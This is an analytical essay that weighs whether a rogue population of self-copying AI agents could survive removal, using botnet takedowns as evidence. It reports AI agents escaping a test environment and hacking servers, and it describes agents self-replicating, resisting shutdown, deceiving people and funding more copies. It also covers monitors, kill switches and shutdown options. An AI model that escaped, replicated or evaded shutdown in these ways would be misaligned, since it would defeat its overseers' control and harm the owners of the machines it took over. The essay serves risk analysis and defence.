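# Botnet and abuse takedowns as evidence on whether a rogue AI agent population could persist

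## Botnets, takedowns and what it means for AI agents to persist

A botnet is a set of infected devices, or bots, that an operator controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Police forces, companies and volunteers have tried to dismantle these networks for more than twenty years, and some of the networks have lasted about that long. Sality began infecting computers in 2003 and was still infecting them when an international operation disrupted it in 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

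An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. In 2026, researchers showed that some agents can break into a computer and set up a working copy of themselves there. If such copies spread without anyone's permission, people would try to remove them. The long campaign against botnets, criminal hosting and fake accounts is the closest thing to evidence on how those efforts would turn out.

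### How an operator builds and commands a botnet

Most infections begin with neglected software or a deceived user. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) lists the main routes: unpatched operating systems and browsers, weak or missing passwords, malicious websites, and tricks that persuade people to install the program themselves. These tricks change over time. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) describes a current example, in which criminals spread the SocGholish malware by placing fake browser updates on websites they have broken into. Routers, web cameras and video recorders are also good targets because few owners ever check the software on them.

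An infected device is of little use to a criminal until it receives orders, which arrive through servers or channels called the botnet's command and control. Early operators often used Internet Relay Chat, a group-chat system, and a defender who found the one server could shut down the whole botnet. Operators then moved to domain names. The malware looks up a name that points to a server, and if the server disappears, the operator points the name at another one. Some malware uses a formula to compute a new list of names every day. The operator needs to register only one name on the list, while a defender has to block all of them. Later versions of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, generated 50,000 names a day.

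A peer-to-peer botnet needs neither a central server nor a domain name. Its infected machines pass instructions to one another, so the operator can send a command to one machine and let it spread. Peer-to-peer botnets are harder to build and manage, which is probably why most botnets still relied on domain names when Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues studied them in *Beheading Hydras* (2013). Of the 45 live botnets they examined, they judged that defenders could probably disable 42 through the domain name system alone.

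### The tools of a takedown

Nadji and colleagues define a botnet takedown as finding and disrupting the botnet's command and control. Takedowns target the few command servers and mostly leave the infected machines alone, because those machines number in the thousands or millions, run many kinds of software, and belong to people who do not know anything is wrong.

The most direct takedown method is to seize the servers. Police obtain a court order, or the hosting company cooperates, and the servers are shut down or taken over. Domain names can be seized in the same way through the registrars that sell them. Eurojust reports that in one week of June 2026, authorities from several countries neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains behind three malware services. Some hosting companies work with the criminals and knowingly ignore or evade abuse complaints, a practice known as bulletproof hosting.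 Other networks can refuse to carry any of these companies' traffic.

Sinkholing redirects infected machines from the operator's server to one run by defenders. Against the Mariposa botnet, which had about 600,000 bots, defenders identified the domain names the bots were looking up, took them over with the registrars' help, and pointed them at their own servers. Against Conficker, a working group reconstructed the formula that generated the bots' domain names and registered all 50,000 of each day's names in advance. A sinkhole also gives defenders a list of victims, because every bot that connects reveals its internet address. abuse.ch's *Sinkholes and Internet Hygiene* explains that internet providers can use such lists to move infected customers to a restricted connection, called a "walled garden", until they have cleaned their machines.

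All of this is disruption, which cuts bots off from their operator but leaves the devices infected. Cleanup removes the malicious software from the devices. Announcements of successful takedowns often blur the two. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities moved against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, the aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications and so prevent further infections and attacks. That is a real gain, but it does not clean the infected devices, and an operator who regains access to them does not have to start again. Mariposa's operators made some progress towards this by bribing a registrar to return their domains. Other operators build a replacement. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns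 Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reported that after a coalition of companies sinkholed the Kelihos.B botnet, a strikingly similar network took its place in less than a day.

Cleanup is slow when it depends on owners. Livingood and colleagues warned that attempts to remove a bot often fail or only partly succeed, and that the only sure method is often to wipe the disk and reinstall everything. Some malware survives even that, and the owner has to replace hardware. Police can sometimes clean infected computers remotely. In the 2023 action against Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into their victims' networks, the FBI redirected the bots' traffic through its own servers and had them download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber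 Takedown*, the operation did not remove other malware already on those machines, some of which Qakbot may well have let in. Remote cleaning also takes legal work. The department and the FBI needed nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 to delete a program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

Criminals rent servers, buy domains and send messages through ordinary customer accounts, so defenders can also disrupt them by getting those accounts closed. The abuse team at a hosting, cloud, domain or platform company, which handles reports of misuse, can close an account in minutes without going to court. This account-level enforcement doesn't affect the machines or the people behind them, so it works only until the abuser opens another account.

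Arresting a botnet's operator stops him from rebuilding it while he is in custody, which seizing servers cannot guarantee. In the March 2026 operation, Canadian and German police targeted the people who ran the botnets while American investigators seized domains and servers. Police can also seize the operators' money, as they did with about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from the Qakbot group. But an arrest is only possible if investigators can identify the operator and he lives somewhere that will arrest him.

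### Two kinds of rogue agent

A rogue AI agent population is a group of copies of an AI agent that run, replicate, and pay for or steal computing without authorization from a developer or owner. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication". The definition covers two different cases, and takedown tools apply differently to each.

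One kind of agent runs its own copy of a model on hardware it has rented or stolen. It needs the model's weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether such an agent could break into other machines and copy itself onto them. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a powerful graphics processor, and planted a different security hole in a web application on each of the last three. They gave a single prompt to an agent on the first machine, running the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The agent broke into the second machine, copied over its weights and supporting software, started the copy and passed it the same prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine,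 and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. This was a favourable run, since in a larger set of single-step trials the same model produced a working copy in only 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse the task.

The other kind of agent calls a company's model through an account. Its instructions and tools can be on any cheap server, but the model runs on the company's computers, and the agent cannot copy the weights because it has no access to them. If the company closes the account, the agent stops, wherever its server is. It can continue only by getting a new account or switching to a different model.

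An agent that depends on an account could in principle set up others that do not, though they would run on a different and perhaps weaker model. Air and colleagues also gave the task to models that outsiders can reach only through an account, and asked them to install Qwen's weights in place of their own. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

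A bot cut off from its operator mostly sits idle, so a takedown can disrupt a botnet without cleaning up the infected machines. An agent that runs its own model makes decisions locally, and in the experiment each copy had no outside dependencies once the transfer was complete. Disrupting such agents would largely require cleanup, because there may be no command server to seize or operator to arrest. Defenders would have to find and disable every copy, or at least disable copies faster than new ones appear.

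### The balance between copying and removal

That last condition is what persistence under active removal means here: new copies appear at least as fast as defenders remove existing ones, over months or years. It can be put as a simple equation. Let N be the number of running agents, b the number of new copies each agent makes per day, and m the removal rate, the fraction of running agents that defenders remove per day. Then the population changes at the rate

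dN/dt = (b − m)N

and, starting from N₀ agents, reaches N₀e^((b − m)t) after t days. If every agent runs the same risk of removal each day, an agent survives for 1/m days on average and makes b/m copies in that time. Everything turns on whether b/m is above or below one, much as an epidemic depends on how many people each patient infects.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 0.05, so that each agent makes one copy every 20 days. The experiment by Air and colleagues would suggest a far higher rate, about 27 copies a day, based on three copies in 161 minutes. But in that experiment, there was always another target available with a suitable processor and a known type of vulnerability. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find such machines or earn the money to rent them, and this would probably limit its growth far more than the time needed to copy itself.

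| Mean survival | Removal rate m | Copies per lifetime (b/m) | Result when b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 | 0.5 | halves in about 14 days |
| 20 days | 0.05 | 1 | stays level |
| 40 days | 0.025 | 2 | doubles in about 28 days |

In the first row the population shrinks by 5% a day. Its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 days, so 10,000 agents fall to about 110 in three months without any major takedown. In the last row the same 10,000 grow to about 95,000 in that time. The agents copy themselves at the same rate in both rows, and the only difference is that defenders are four times slower in the last.

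If the defenders in the last row removed 95% of the agents in a single overnight takedown, the survivors would have to multiply twentyfold to recover, which would take ln 20 / 0.025, or about 120 days. After a 99% takedown, recovery would take about 184 days. Recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the takedown shrinks the population, so even a very large takedown achieves less than it appears to unless defenders can repeat it every few months. Keeping mean survival below 20 days would turn growth into permanent decline.

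The same arithmetic explains why disrupting a botnet can be worthwhile even when it cleans no infected devices. If new infections depend on the operator's orders, a lasting sinkhole pushes b close to zero. The botnet then shrinks as fast as owners clean or discard their devices, and researchers have measured the resulting half-lives. Seizing a command server would not change b for agents that copy themselves on their own initiative.

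One of the equation's important simplifications is that it assumes an endless supply of machines. If the number of usable hosts is fixed at K, copying slows as the free ones run out. In the standard version of the model, which replaces b with b(1 − N/K), the population levels off at K(1 − m/b). With the figures in the last row of the table, that is half of all usable hosts. K may be small for an agent that needs expensive processors, in which case even a persistent population would be small.

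It also treats every agent as equally easy to find. Suppose that 90% of agents are on attentive hosting companies' servers and last 10 days on average, the other 10% are on negligent companies' servers and last 40, and each copy uses the same kind of host as its parent. The average removal rate starts at 0.0925 per day, nearly twice b, and the population falls to about 39% of its original size after 39 days. Defenders who watched only the first month would think they were winning. But the population then grows, and by day 92 it is back to its original size and consists almost entirely of agents on negligent hosts.

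Chance also matters when few agents survive. If b is twice m, a single surviving agent's line has an even chance of eventually dying out, because defenders may catch the agent before it copies itself. With ten independent survivors, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. A takedown that leaves two or three agents running might therefore eliminate the population by luck, but one that leaves 500 almost certainly would not.

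Finally, b and m change over time because both sides learn. When botnet operators lost their central servers, they switched to generated domain names and peer-to-peer commands. Defenders then registered the names in advance and sinkholed the peers. Agents might similarly find new kinds of host or become harder to recognise, while companies might patch the vulnerabilities the agents relied on and learn to spot them sooner. A value of m measured in the first month would therefore be a poor estimate of m in the twelfth.

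## The view that a rogue AI population would survive removal

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told The Guardian in May 2026 that the world was fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade ran an experiment in which an AI agent copied itself across machines in four countries. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports Ladish's remark and a security expert's objection that Palisade's test machines were much easier targets than a monitored company network.

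Other AI safety researchers had argued for the same conclusion before Ladish. Those who study "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", meaning AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for months without supervision, published the fullest case in March 2026. Their argument has four premises:

1. Large botnets have outlasted years of enforcement.
2. They lasted because they were spread across many machines and many countries.
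3. Rogue agents would be at least as spread out, and could also adapt to what defenders did.
4. Defenders have no switch that would stop every copy at once.

The two premises about botnets are historical claims that anyone can check against the record of takedowns. The premise about agents is a prediction. The claim about the off switch is partly checkable and partly a prediction, because engineers can describe how the internet is built, but nobody knows how well a rogue agent would cope with a partial shutdown.

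People who accept the argument disagree about what persistence would lead to. Some claim only that agents about as capable as people might be hard to shut down completely, even if governments made a concerted effort, and accept that the world could keep such agents away from most of the powerful processors. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, goes much further. He compares a self-copying agent to an endemic virus and gives a 60% chance that agents able to copy themselves, hide and resist shutdown would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of human control.

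### The precedents

The March 2026 case cites three kinds of online crime that enforcement has failed to eliminate. Large botnets have stayed active for years. Images of child sexual abuse still circulate on Google Drive and on dark-web networks, which conceal where their users and servers are. After police closed Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, underground markets re-emerged within months.

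These cases are documented, but only the botnets clearly fit the explanation that dispersal makes a target hard to remove. Silk Road was a single website, and police closed it for good. The trade came back because the buyers and sellers remained and someone else opened a new market. Google can delete any file it finds on its own servers, so abuse images persist there because people keep uploading them. In both cases, people kept up with the removals by opening new markets or uploading more images. Rogue agents would have to do the replacing themselves or find people willing to help.

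Even for botnets, it is hard to separate dispersal from other reasons they survive. An operator who stays free can rebuild his network, and a computer's owner won't remove an infection he hasn't noticed. Both would be true of a botnet confined to one country. Dispersal adds to the difficulty because police in one country can't simply seize a server in another. The researchers expect this problem to be worse with agents. Cloud companies, police forces and governments with competing interests would all have to cooperate to find every copy, because any cluster they missed could rebuild the rest.

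### Why agents might be harder to remove than bots

Segerie describes an agent that opens an account with a cloud company, rents a machine, installs its weights there and starts a copy. He thinks much depends on whether the agent can earn the rent. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and the agent can reliably make $1 an hour, it can keep running indefinitely, and any extra income can pay for more copies. He expects the number of agents to grow roughly exponentially at first and then level off.

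How fast such a population grew would depend heavily on the agents' profit margin. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's rent is $1 an hour and that starting a new copy takes a week's rent, or $168. An agent that makes $1.10 an hour saves $2.40 a day and can fund a copy every 70 days. If defenders removed agents after 60 days on average, the population would shrink. An agent that makes $1.50 an hour can fund a copy every 14 days, and the population would grow quickly despite the same rate of removal.

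Segerie also argues that removal could never be final. The original model would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete it. Even if every cloud company restarted its machines, people could download the model and launch it again, or copies could lie dormant on personal computers. The agent could spread again if it survived in just one place.

The last step of this argument depends on how fast agents are copied compared with how fast they are removed. A restarted population still dies out if the copying rate b is less than the removal rate m. If b is half of m, each restart produces an average of only two agents, counting the first, before dying out. A steady stream of restarts is more serious. If people launched ten agents a day, with b at 0.05 and m at 0.1 per day, the population would settle at 10 / (0.1 − 0.05), or 200 running agents. So weights that nobody can delete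 would make complete eradication very unlikely, but the number of running agents would still depend on how fast defenders removed them.

People who hold this view expect agents to differ from bots mainly in their ability to adapt. A bot runs the same code until its operator sends an update, whereas an agent could try another kind of host if one kind kept shutting it down. Some proponents also expect agents to split into many separate groups that behave differently, so that finding one group would not expose the others. They point out that states have rarely eliminated insurgencies or hacker networks completely.

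Better technical defences might not be enough, because agents could also deceive people. *All Compute Is Food*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with Ladish, reports his view that people would remain vulnerable to deception even if defenders had more computing power and earlier access to the best models. He compares environments including personal laptops and the largest cloud companies' data centres, and expects some to be harder for agents to colonise than others.

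Agents with money might also buy protection from corrupt officials in weak states, much as scam centres in Myanmar pay local militias to leave them alone. The researchers who raise this possibility call it highly speculative. An agent would need diplomatic skills well beyond those required for hacking, and it might have to pose as a human criminal group because few officials would trust an AI.

The same researchers say their argument depends on several conditions. An agent has to cover its costs, and early agents might fail to do so and die out. It has to keep pursuing its own goals, which could drift over time. It also has to resist its developer, who may have built in a kill switch. Developers or outsiders have used such switches to disable malware, including the WannaCry worm and the Mozi botnet. Even if agents met all these conditions, the researchers think that constant pressure from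 the authorities might hold their numbers steady. They worry most about developments that would upset that balance, such as agents that learn to improve themselves faster than defenders can respond.

### What agents had done by late 2026

The evidence that agents could do these things comes from laboratory tests and a few incidents, none of which involved a lasting population. Sourbut (2026) points out in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents have already broken into computer systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

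In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it in September when he warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, also quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who blamed extremely lax security around the test and said the agents had done what they were trained to do. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that experts doubted whether Amodei's scenario was feasible. The break-in is good evidence that agents can get past defences, but much weaker evidence that they could keep running once people started looking for them.

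Anthropic published experiments in October that bear more directly on the prediction. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could perform many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic also demonstrated replication across a simplified test network. It suggested that agents could get the computing power they needed from cheap internet-connected devices, which would make them about as widely scattered as bots. The company said small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

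Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. The researchers who wrote in March had guessed at 2028 to 2030 for a harder capability, sustaining long campaigns against well-defended networks. Persistence takes more than copying, so Anthropic could be right about the date and a population might still fail to last.

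### The missing off switch

Agents that run their own models may have no command servers to seize, and the internet has no central point that all their traffic must pass through. Encryption would hide the content of their messages from network operators. Nobody can isolate machines across the whole internet as a company can within its own network.

AI companies are building ways to stop their own systems in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such a system could prevent an escape, but it would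 not help against an agent already running its own weights on someone else's computer.

A switch built into the hardware would reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that authorities could deny computing power to a rogue agent. Chips without the mechanism would keep working, and Axios notes that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put it in every one. Axios adds that existing versions would need strengthening against sophisticated tampering.

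In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do without such preparation. He examined three emergency measures that might work worldwide and that one government could conceivably take alone at short notice.

The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. The pulses could also wreck the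 power grids people would need to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop agents from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest networks could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. The government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
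- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. This makes the system an easier target, but stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an agent could connect by numerical address without using names at all.
- **Physical connections.** More than a thousand exchange points link networks to one another, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

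None of these would delete any copies of the agent. Defenders would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of power and water systems. Segerie thinks a long shutdown would eventually starve cities, because the world's logistics depend on the internet.

Vermeer thinks defensive AI is more promising, though still highly speculative. One type would spread to the computers that the rogue AI was using and compete with it for processing power. Another would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This second type might have a decisive advantage, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. But if it were restrained enough for people to control, it might lose to an unrestrained rogue AI, and without those restraints it might escape control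 itself.

Vermeer's findings are good evidence that no global off switch exists, at least for one government acting alone in a hurry. They are weaker evidence about slower and more local removal, because he deliberately left out measures such as cutting power to data centres and isolating parts of networks. He also assumed an opponent that could survive without human maintainers and threatened humanity as a whole, which is far more than an agent needs to persist. He also concludes that governments should plan coordinated local, national and regional responses before a crisis. Those responses could shrink a population without a global switch, if together they were fast enough.

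## The views that enforcement would contain it, or that botnets are the wrong comparison

Police have no single way to shut down cybercrime, but they contain it through constant work. Some people expect the same with rogue agents. They think some agents would always remain, but steady enforcement would keep them few and weak. Others think botnets are a poor comparison. Some of these critics expect agents to be easier to remove than bots because agents need expensive hardware, while others expect them to be harder to remove because they can change their methods.

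### Keeping the numbers down

The March 2026 case for persistence also describes a milder outcome, in which rogue agents become the "roaches of the internet". They overrun unprotected computing clusters, but constant pressure from the authorities stops them from spreading further, much as it does with cybercriminals now. The researchers add that agents might not manage even this if spare computing were scarce or if other AI agents got to it first.

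A rogue agent population that enforcement only contains would still persist, because removal would only be keeping pace with copying. People who expect containment can therefore agree that rogue agents would survive and disagree only about how many.

Something has to hold the number steady, though. If the copying rate b and the removal rate m never change, the population stays level only if they happen to be equal. A shortage of machines could hold it steady, and so could defenders who work harder as the nuisance grows. Suppose defenders remove a fraction m₀ of agents per day when agents are rare, and that this rate rises by c for each agent running. Then

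dN/dt = (b − m₀ − cN)N

and, as long as b is above m₀, the population settles at (b − m₀)/c. If b is 0.05, m₀ is 0.025 and the removal rate rises by 0.025 for every 1,000 agents, it settles at 1,000. Defenders who responded twice as strongly to growth would halve that to 500, but they would never reach zero this way. To eliminate the population they would have to raise m₀ above b. In this example, that means removing more than 5% of agents a day even when hardly any are left and nobody is complaining about them.

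One commenter on Segerie's 2024 post expected that agents would become easier to detect as their numbers grew, and that those that spent a lot of money would also have to fool the police. The commenter thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on computing. Gedeon, who worked on the post with Segerie, thought it could be quite feasible to make every computing provider check its customers' identities, and that this would slow an agent's first steps a lot.

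But enforcement responds to harm more than to population size. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post about agents that copy themselves from server to server, points out that a harmless agent would look like any other web application that calls a language model. For agents like that, c would be close to zero, and the population could grow large before anyone acted against it.

The comparison with cybercriminals has another weakness. Fear of prison keeps some people out of crime, so enforcement reduces the number of criminals without having to catch them all. Even Rohlf (2024), who is otherwise sceptical that agents will replicate on their own, doubts in *AI Replication* that this would work on an AI: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Without deterrence, defenders would have to rely entirely on removing agents and denying them machines and money.

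### Sality as a test case

People who run takedowns can point to a recent success against Sality, a botnet that looked almost impossible to dismantle. Its peer-to-peer design had protected it from system-wide disruption for an exceptionally long time, according to Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026). Martin's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) reports that defenders then used that design against it and cut more than 15,000 infected computers off from the operators. Tillmann Werner of the security company CrowdStrike said it was the most complex botnet takeover his company had ever conducted and that it took extensive reverse-engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

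*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, warns that no party has the authority to shut down a self-copying population everywhere once it is loose. A company can limit its own agents beforehand, for example by capping how many copies they make and how much they spend, but this does nothing about agents that have already escaped. Nobody had authority over every computer infected with Sality either, but it was enough for authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania to work with CrowdStrike and a nonprofit, the Shadowserver Foundation.

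Someone who expects persistence would reply that Sality ran for 23 years before the takedown. The takedown also left the infections in place. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning the infected machines as a longer task that was only beginning. Sality is therefore good evidence that defenders can defeat a decentralised design with enough work, but weak evidence that they would do so quickly or that the same method would stop agents that need no operator.

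### Ordinary defences and very fast attacks

Marcus Hutchins stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and later worked on several botnet takedowns. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his MalwareTech website in September 2026, he argued that companies don't need AI to defend against AI attackers, because self-spreading attacks are old and the defences against them are well understood.

He begins with speed. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Language models copy themselves more slowly. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy took about 54 minutes, nearly 400 times as long as one of Slammer's doublings.

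Hutchins thinks most companies lose to attackers because they wait for an alarm and then try to react. In 2025 intruders took 29 minutes on average to get from the first machine they controlled to another one or to more powerful access, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A company may need days to review the alarm, agree on a response and carry it out. He recommends measures that work however fast the attacker is:

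- storing passwords in a protected part of the machine that an intruder can't read
- giving every machine a different administrator password
- blocking connections between machines that have no reason to communicate
- automatically disconnecting any machine that shows clear signs of password theft

He also cites a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The model took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. Hutchins puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success and says a criminal could hire several people for that. This evidence will weaken over time, because the model's success rate was still rising as the testers gave it a larger budget, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The cost would also matter much less to an agent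 that ran its model on stolen hardware.

His main argument doesn't depend on that test. Most of these defences would lower the copying rate b by leaving fewer machines open to attack. If agents attacked machines at random and a fraction h of machines were immune, b would fall to b(1 − h), and the population would shrink once h exceeded 1 − m/b. With b at 0.05 and m at 0.025, protecting half of all machines would stop growth. If b were 0.25, stopping growth would take 90%. Agents that looked for weak targets would be harder to stop than this suggests, because they would waste fewer attempts on protected machines.

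Hutchins was advising individual companies, and a company can be safe while a population of agents runs on machines elsewhere. He acknowledges that defences often fail now. Many companies leave security products on their default settings, and others receive so many alarms that they miss the real ones. Some evict an intruder but leave the stolen passwords working.

Hutchins's own example also supports the other side. WannaCry's kill switch stopped the worm from encrypting files but not from spreading, and he says that anyone who connects a bare server to the internet and watches the usual attack routes will still see it. So the worm has persisted for nine years, mostly as background noise, which is close to what the "roaches" outcome would look like.

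### Agents need better machines than bots do

A bot can run on a cheap web camera, but an agent that carries its own model needs a machine powerful enough to run it. Rohlf's essay starts from that difference. He expected an agent to need specific graphics processors and the money for them. He thought it could probably earn its running costs from freelance work or rewards for reporting software flaws, though not enough to train new models. Ransomware might earn that much, but it would also attract attention from police and security researchers.

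Rohlf also asked why worms that swept the whole internet, common until the 2010s, had become rare. He gave several reasons:

- Software flaws became more valuable, so attackers saved them for spying and sabotage.
- New protections made server software harder to exploit.
- Owners installed security updates sooner.
- Defenders got better at detecting worms and organised to sinkhole them.
- The machines on the internet became more varied, so one flaw opened fewer of them.
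- Attackers came to prefer stealth to the noise a worm makes.

He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because he thought no model could find and exploit weaknesses in real time. The experiment by Air and colleagues has made that reason out of date. His point about hardware still holds, as do some of his reasons for the decline of worms. Faster updates and organised sinkholing would still help against agents. The variety of machines would help less, because an agent that fails to get in one way can try another.

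Others base an economic argument on the hardware point. The owner of an infected router loses almost nothing and may never notice, but the owner of processors that could be rented out by the hour has good reason to notice a stranger using them, and to wipe the machines if necessary. If that is right, agents would last the shortest time on the machines that suit them best. One proponent, writing on a forum in 2026, forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing used to run AI models. That limit would contain their share of computing, but 1% of a very large total could still support many agents.

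The hardware argument is strongest for the largest models. Air and colleagues accept that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. But they say each generation brings self-replication closer to running on cheaper machines, and that containment will become much harder once it can. Powerful hardware also isn't always closely watched. A commenter on Segerie's post said they had rented three machines the week before, each with eight high-end AI processors, without an identity check.

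Some agents avoid the hardware problem by calling a company's model through an account. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, such an agent's distinctive part is a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, which it can copy to almost any server in about a second. It depends on its account with the model company, on a hosting company that can shut down its server, and on payment firms that can cut off its money. Defenders might also find a security flaw in the software that runs it. The post predicts that shutdown will range from simple to very difficult. The hardest case would be an agent that uses an open-weight model on a network designed to have no one in control.

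The hardware objection holds for agents that run large models themselves, which are also the ones people worry about most. It is much weaker for agents that run small models or use a model hosted by a company.

### Agents can change their methods

The opposite complaint is that botnets make removal look too easy. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the holes it uses stops it from spreading. *Personality Self-Replicators* says that computer viruses copy themselves easily but "lack agency and adaptability", while agents could have both.

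A 2026 laboratory experiment showed how the difference might matter. Researchers released an AI worm on a test network of Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices. The worm ran an open-weight model on machines it had broken into and used the model to work out an attack for each new target. It spread through weaknesses common in real company networks, and no single update could have stopped it. Because it ran on stolen computing power, the attacker paid nothing extra for each new infection.

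Adaptation could also make takedowns require more work. CrowdStrike could study Sality's software and use what it learned against thousands of bots, because they all communicated the same way. If agents rewrote their own tools and changed how they communicated, defenders might have to repeat much of that work for each group. The population could also change without any agent planning it, because agents can edit the text files that define them, and those whose edits help them survive will leave more copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that defenders might stop such a population early on but find it much harder, or even impossible, later.

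People who find the botnet comparison useful can reasonably reply that botnet operators have changed their methods in response to takedowns, even if the code in each bot is fixed. The record therefore already shows what happens when defenders face an intelligent opponent. Agents might adapt faster, and each could adapt separately. But a botnet operator can improve every bot with one update, while agents that share nothing would each have to solve the same problem.

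An agent's flexibility also gives defenders a new way to attack it. Because the agent reads text and acts on it, defenders can leave text that misleads it, a technique called prompt injection. Rohlf suggested that developers might build models so that other computers could identify them or limit their abilities in this way, though he acknowledged that bad actors could probably remove such a feature. Copies of the same model may also share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one could work on many.

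The two sceptics disagree about whether AI favours defenders. Rohlf expects AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only marginally. Hutchins thinks a defending AI has the harder job, because it has to sort through far more information and avoid disrupting the business it protects, while an attacking AI only has to find one route that works. Some forum writers side with Rohlf, arguing that a system that the best AI models have already attacked and repaired should resist the smaller models that rogue agents could afford to run. A security consultant replied that at least two in three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a moderately skilled attacker who targeted them. The consultant admitted to seeing a skewed sample, since clients often call during a break-in, but the forum writers' argument still depends on companies installing the better defences.

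Both objections to the botnet comparison could be true at once. Scarce hardware would limit how many agents could run, while adaptation would make the remaining ones harder to find. The result might be a small population that is very difficult to eliminate. Botnet takedowns can't show how large each effect would be, but they can provide evidence about the separate steps of removal.

### The questions that divide the views

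Eight disagreements recur in these arguments, and evidence can bear on each of them.

1. **Central control:** Can defenders dismantle a network that has no central server? If they have done it only by sending bots false instructions, their success says little about agents that take no instructions.
2. **Cleanup speed:** How fast does an infected population shrink once it stops growing? A half-life of a few weeks would favour containment. A half-life of a year or more would mean that slow copying was enough for persistence.
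3. **Rebuilding:** When a botnet returns after a takedown, is that because some bots survived or because its operators stayed free? Agents could rebuild from survivors, but they might have no human operators to start again from nothing.
4. **Uncooperative hosts:** How much criminal activity can move to hosting companies that ignore complaints, and how well does it survive when other networks cut those companies off?
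5. **Detection and coordination:** How long does abuse usually continue before someone notices it, and how long do the people who must act then take to agree? Cases in which the abuse did little visible harm would be the most informative.
6. **Accounts:** Do bans reduce the number of abusers, or do abusers simply open new accounts at a price they can afford? The answer matters most for agents that call a company's model.
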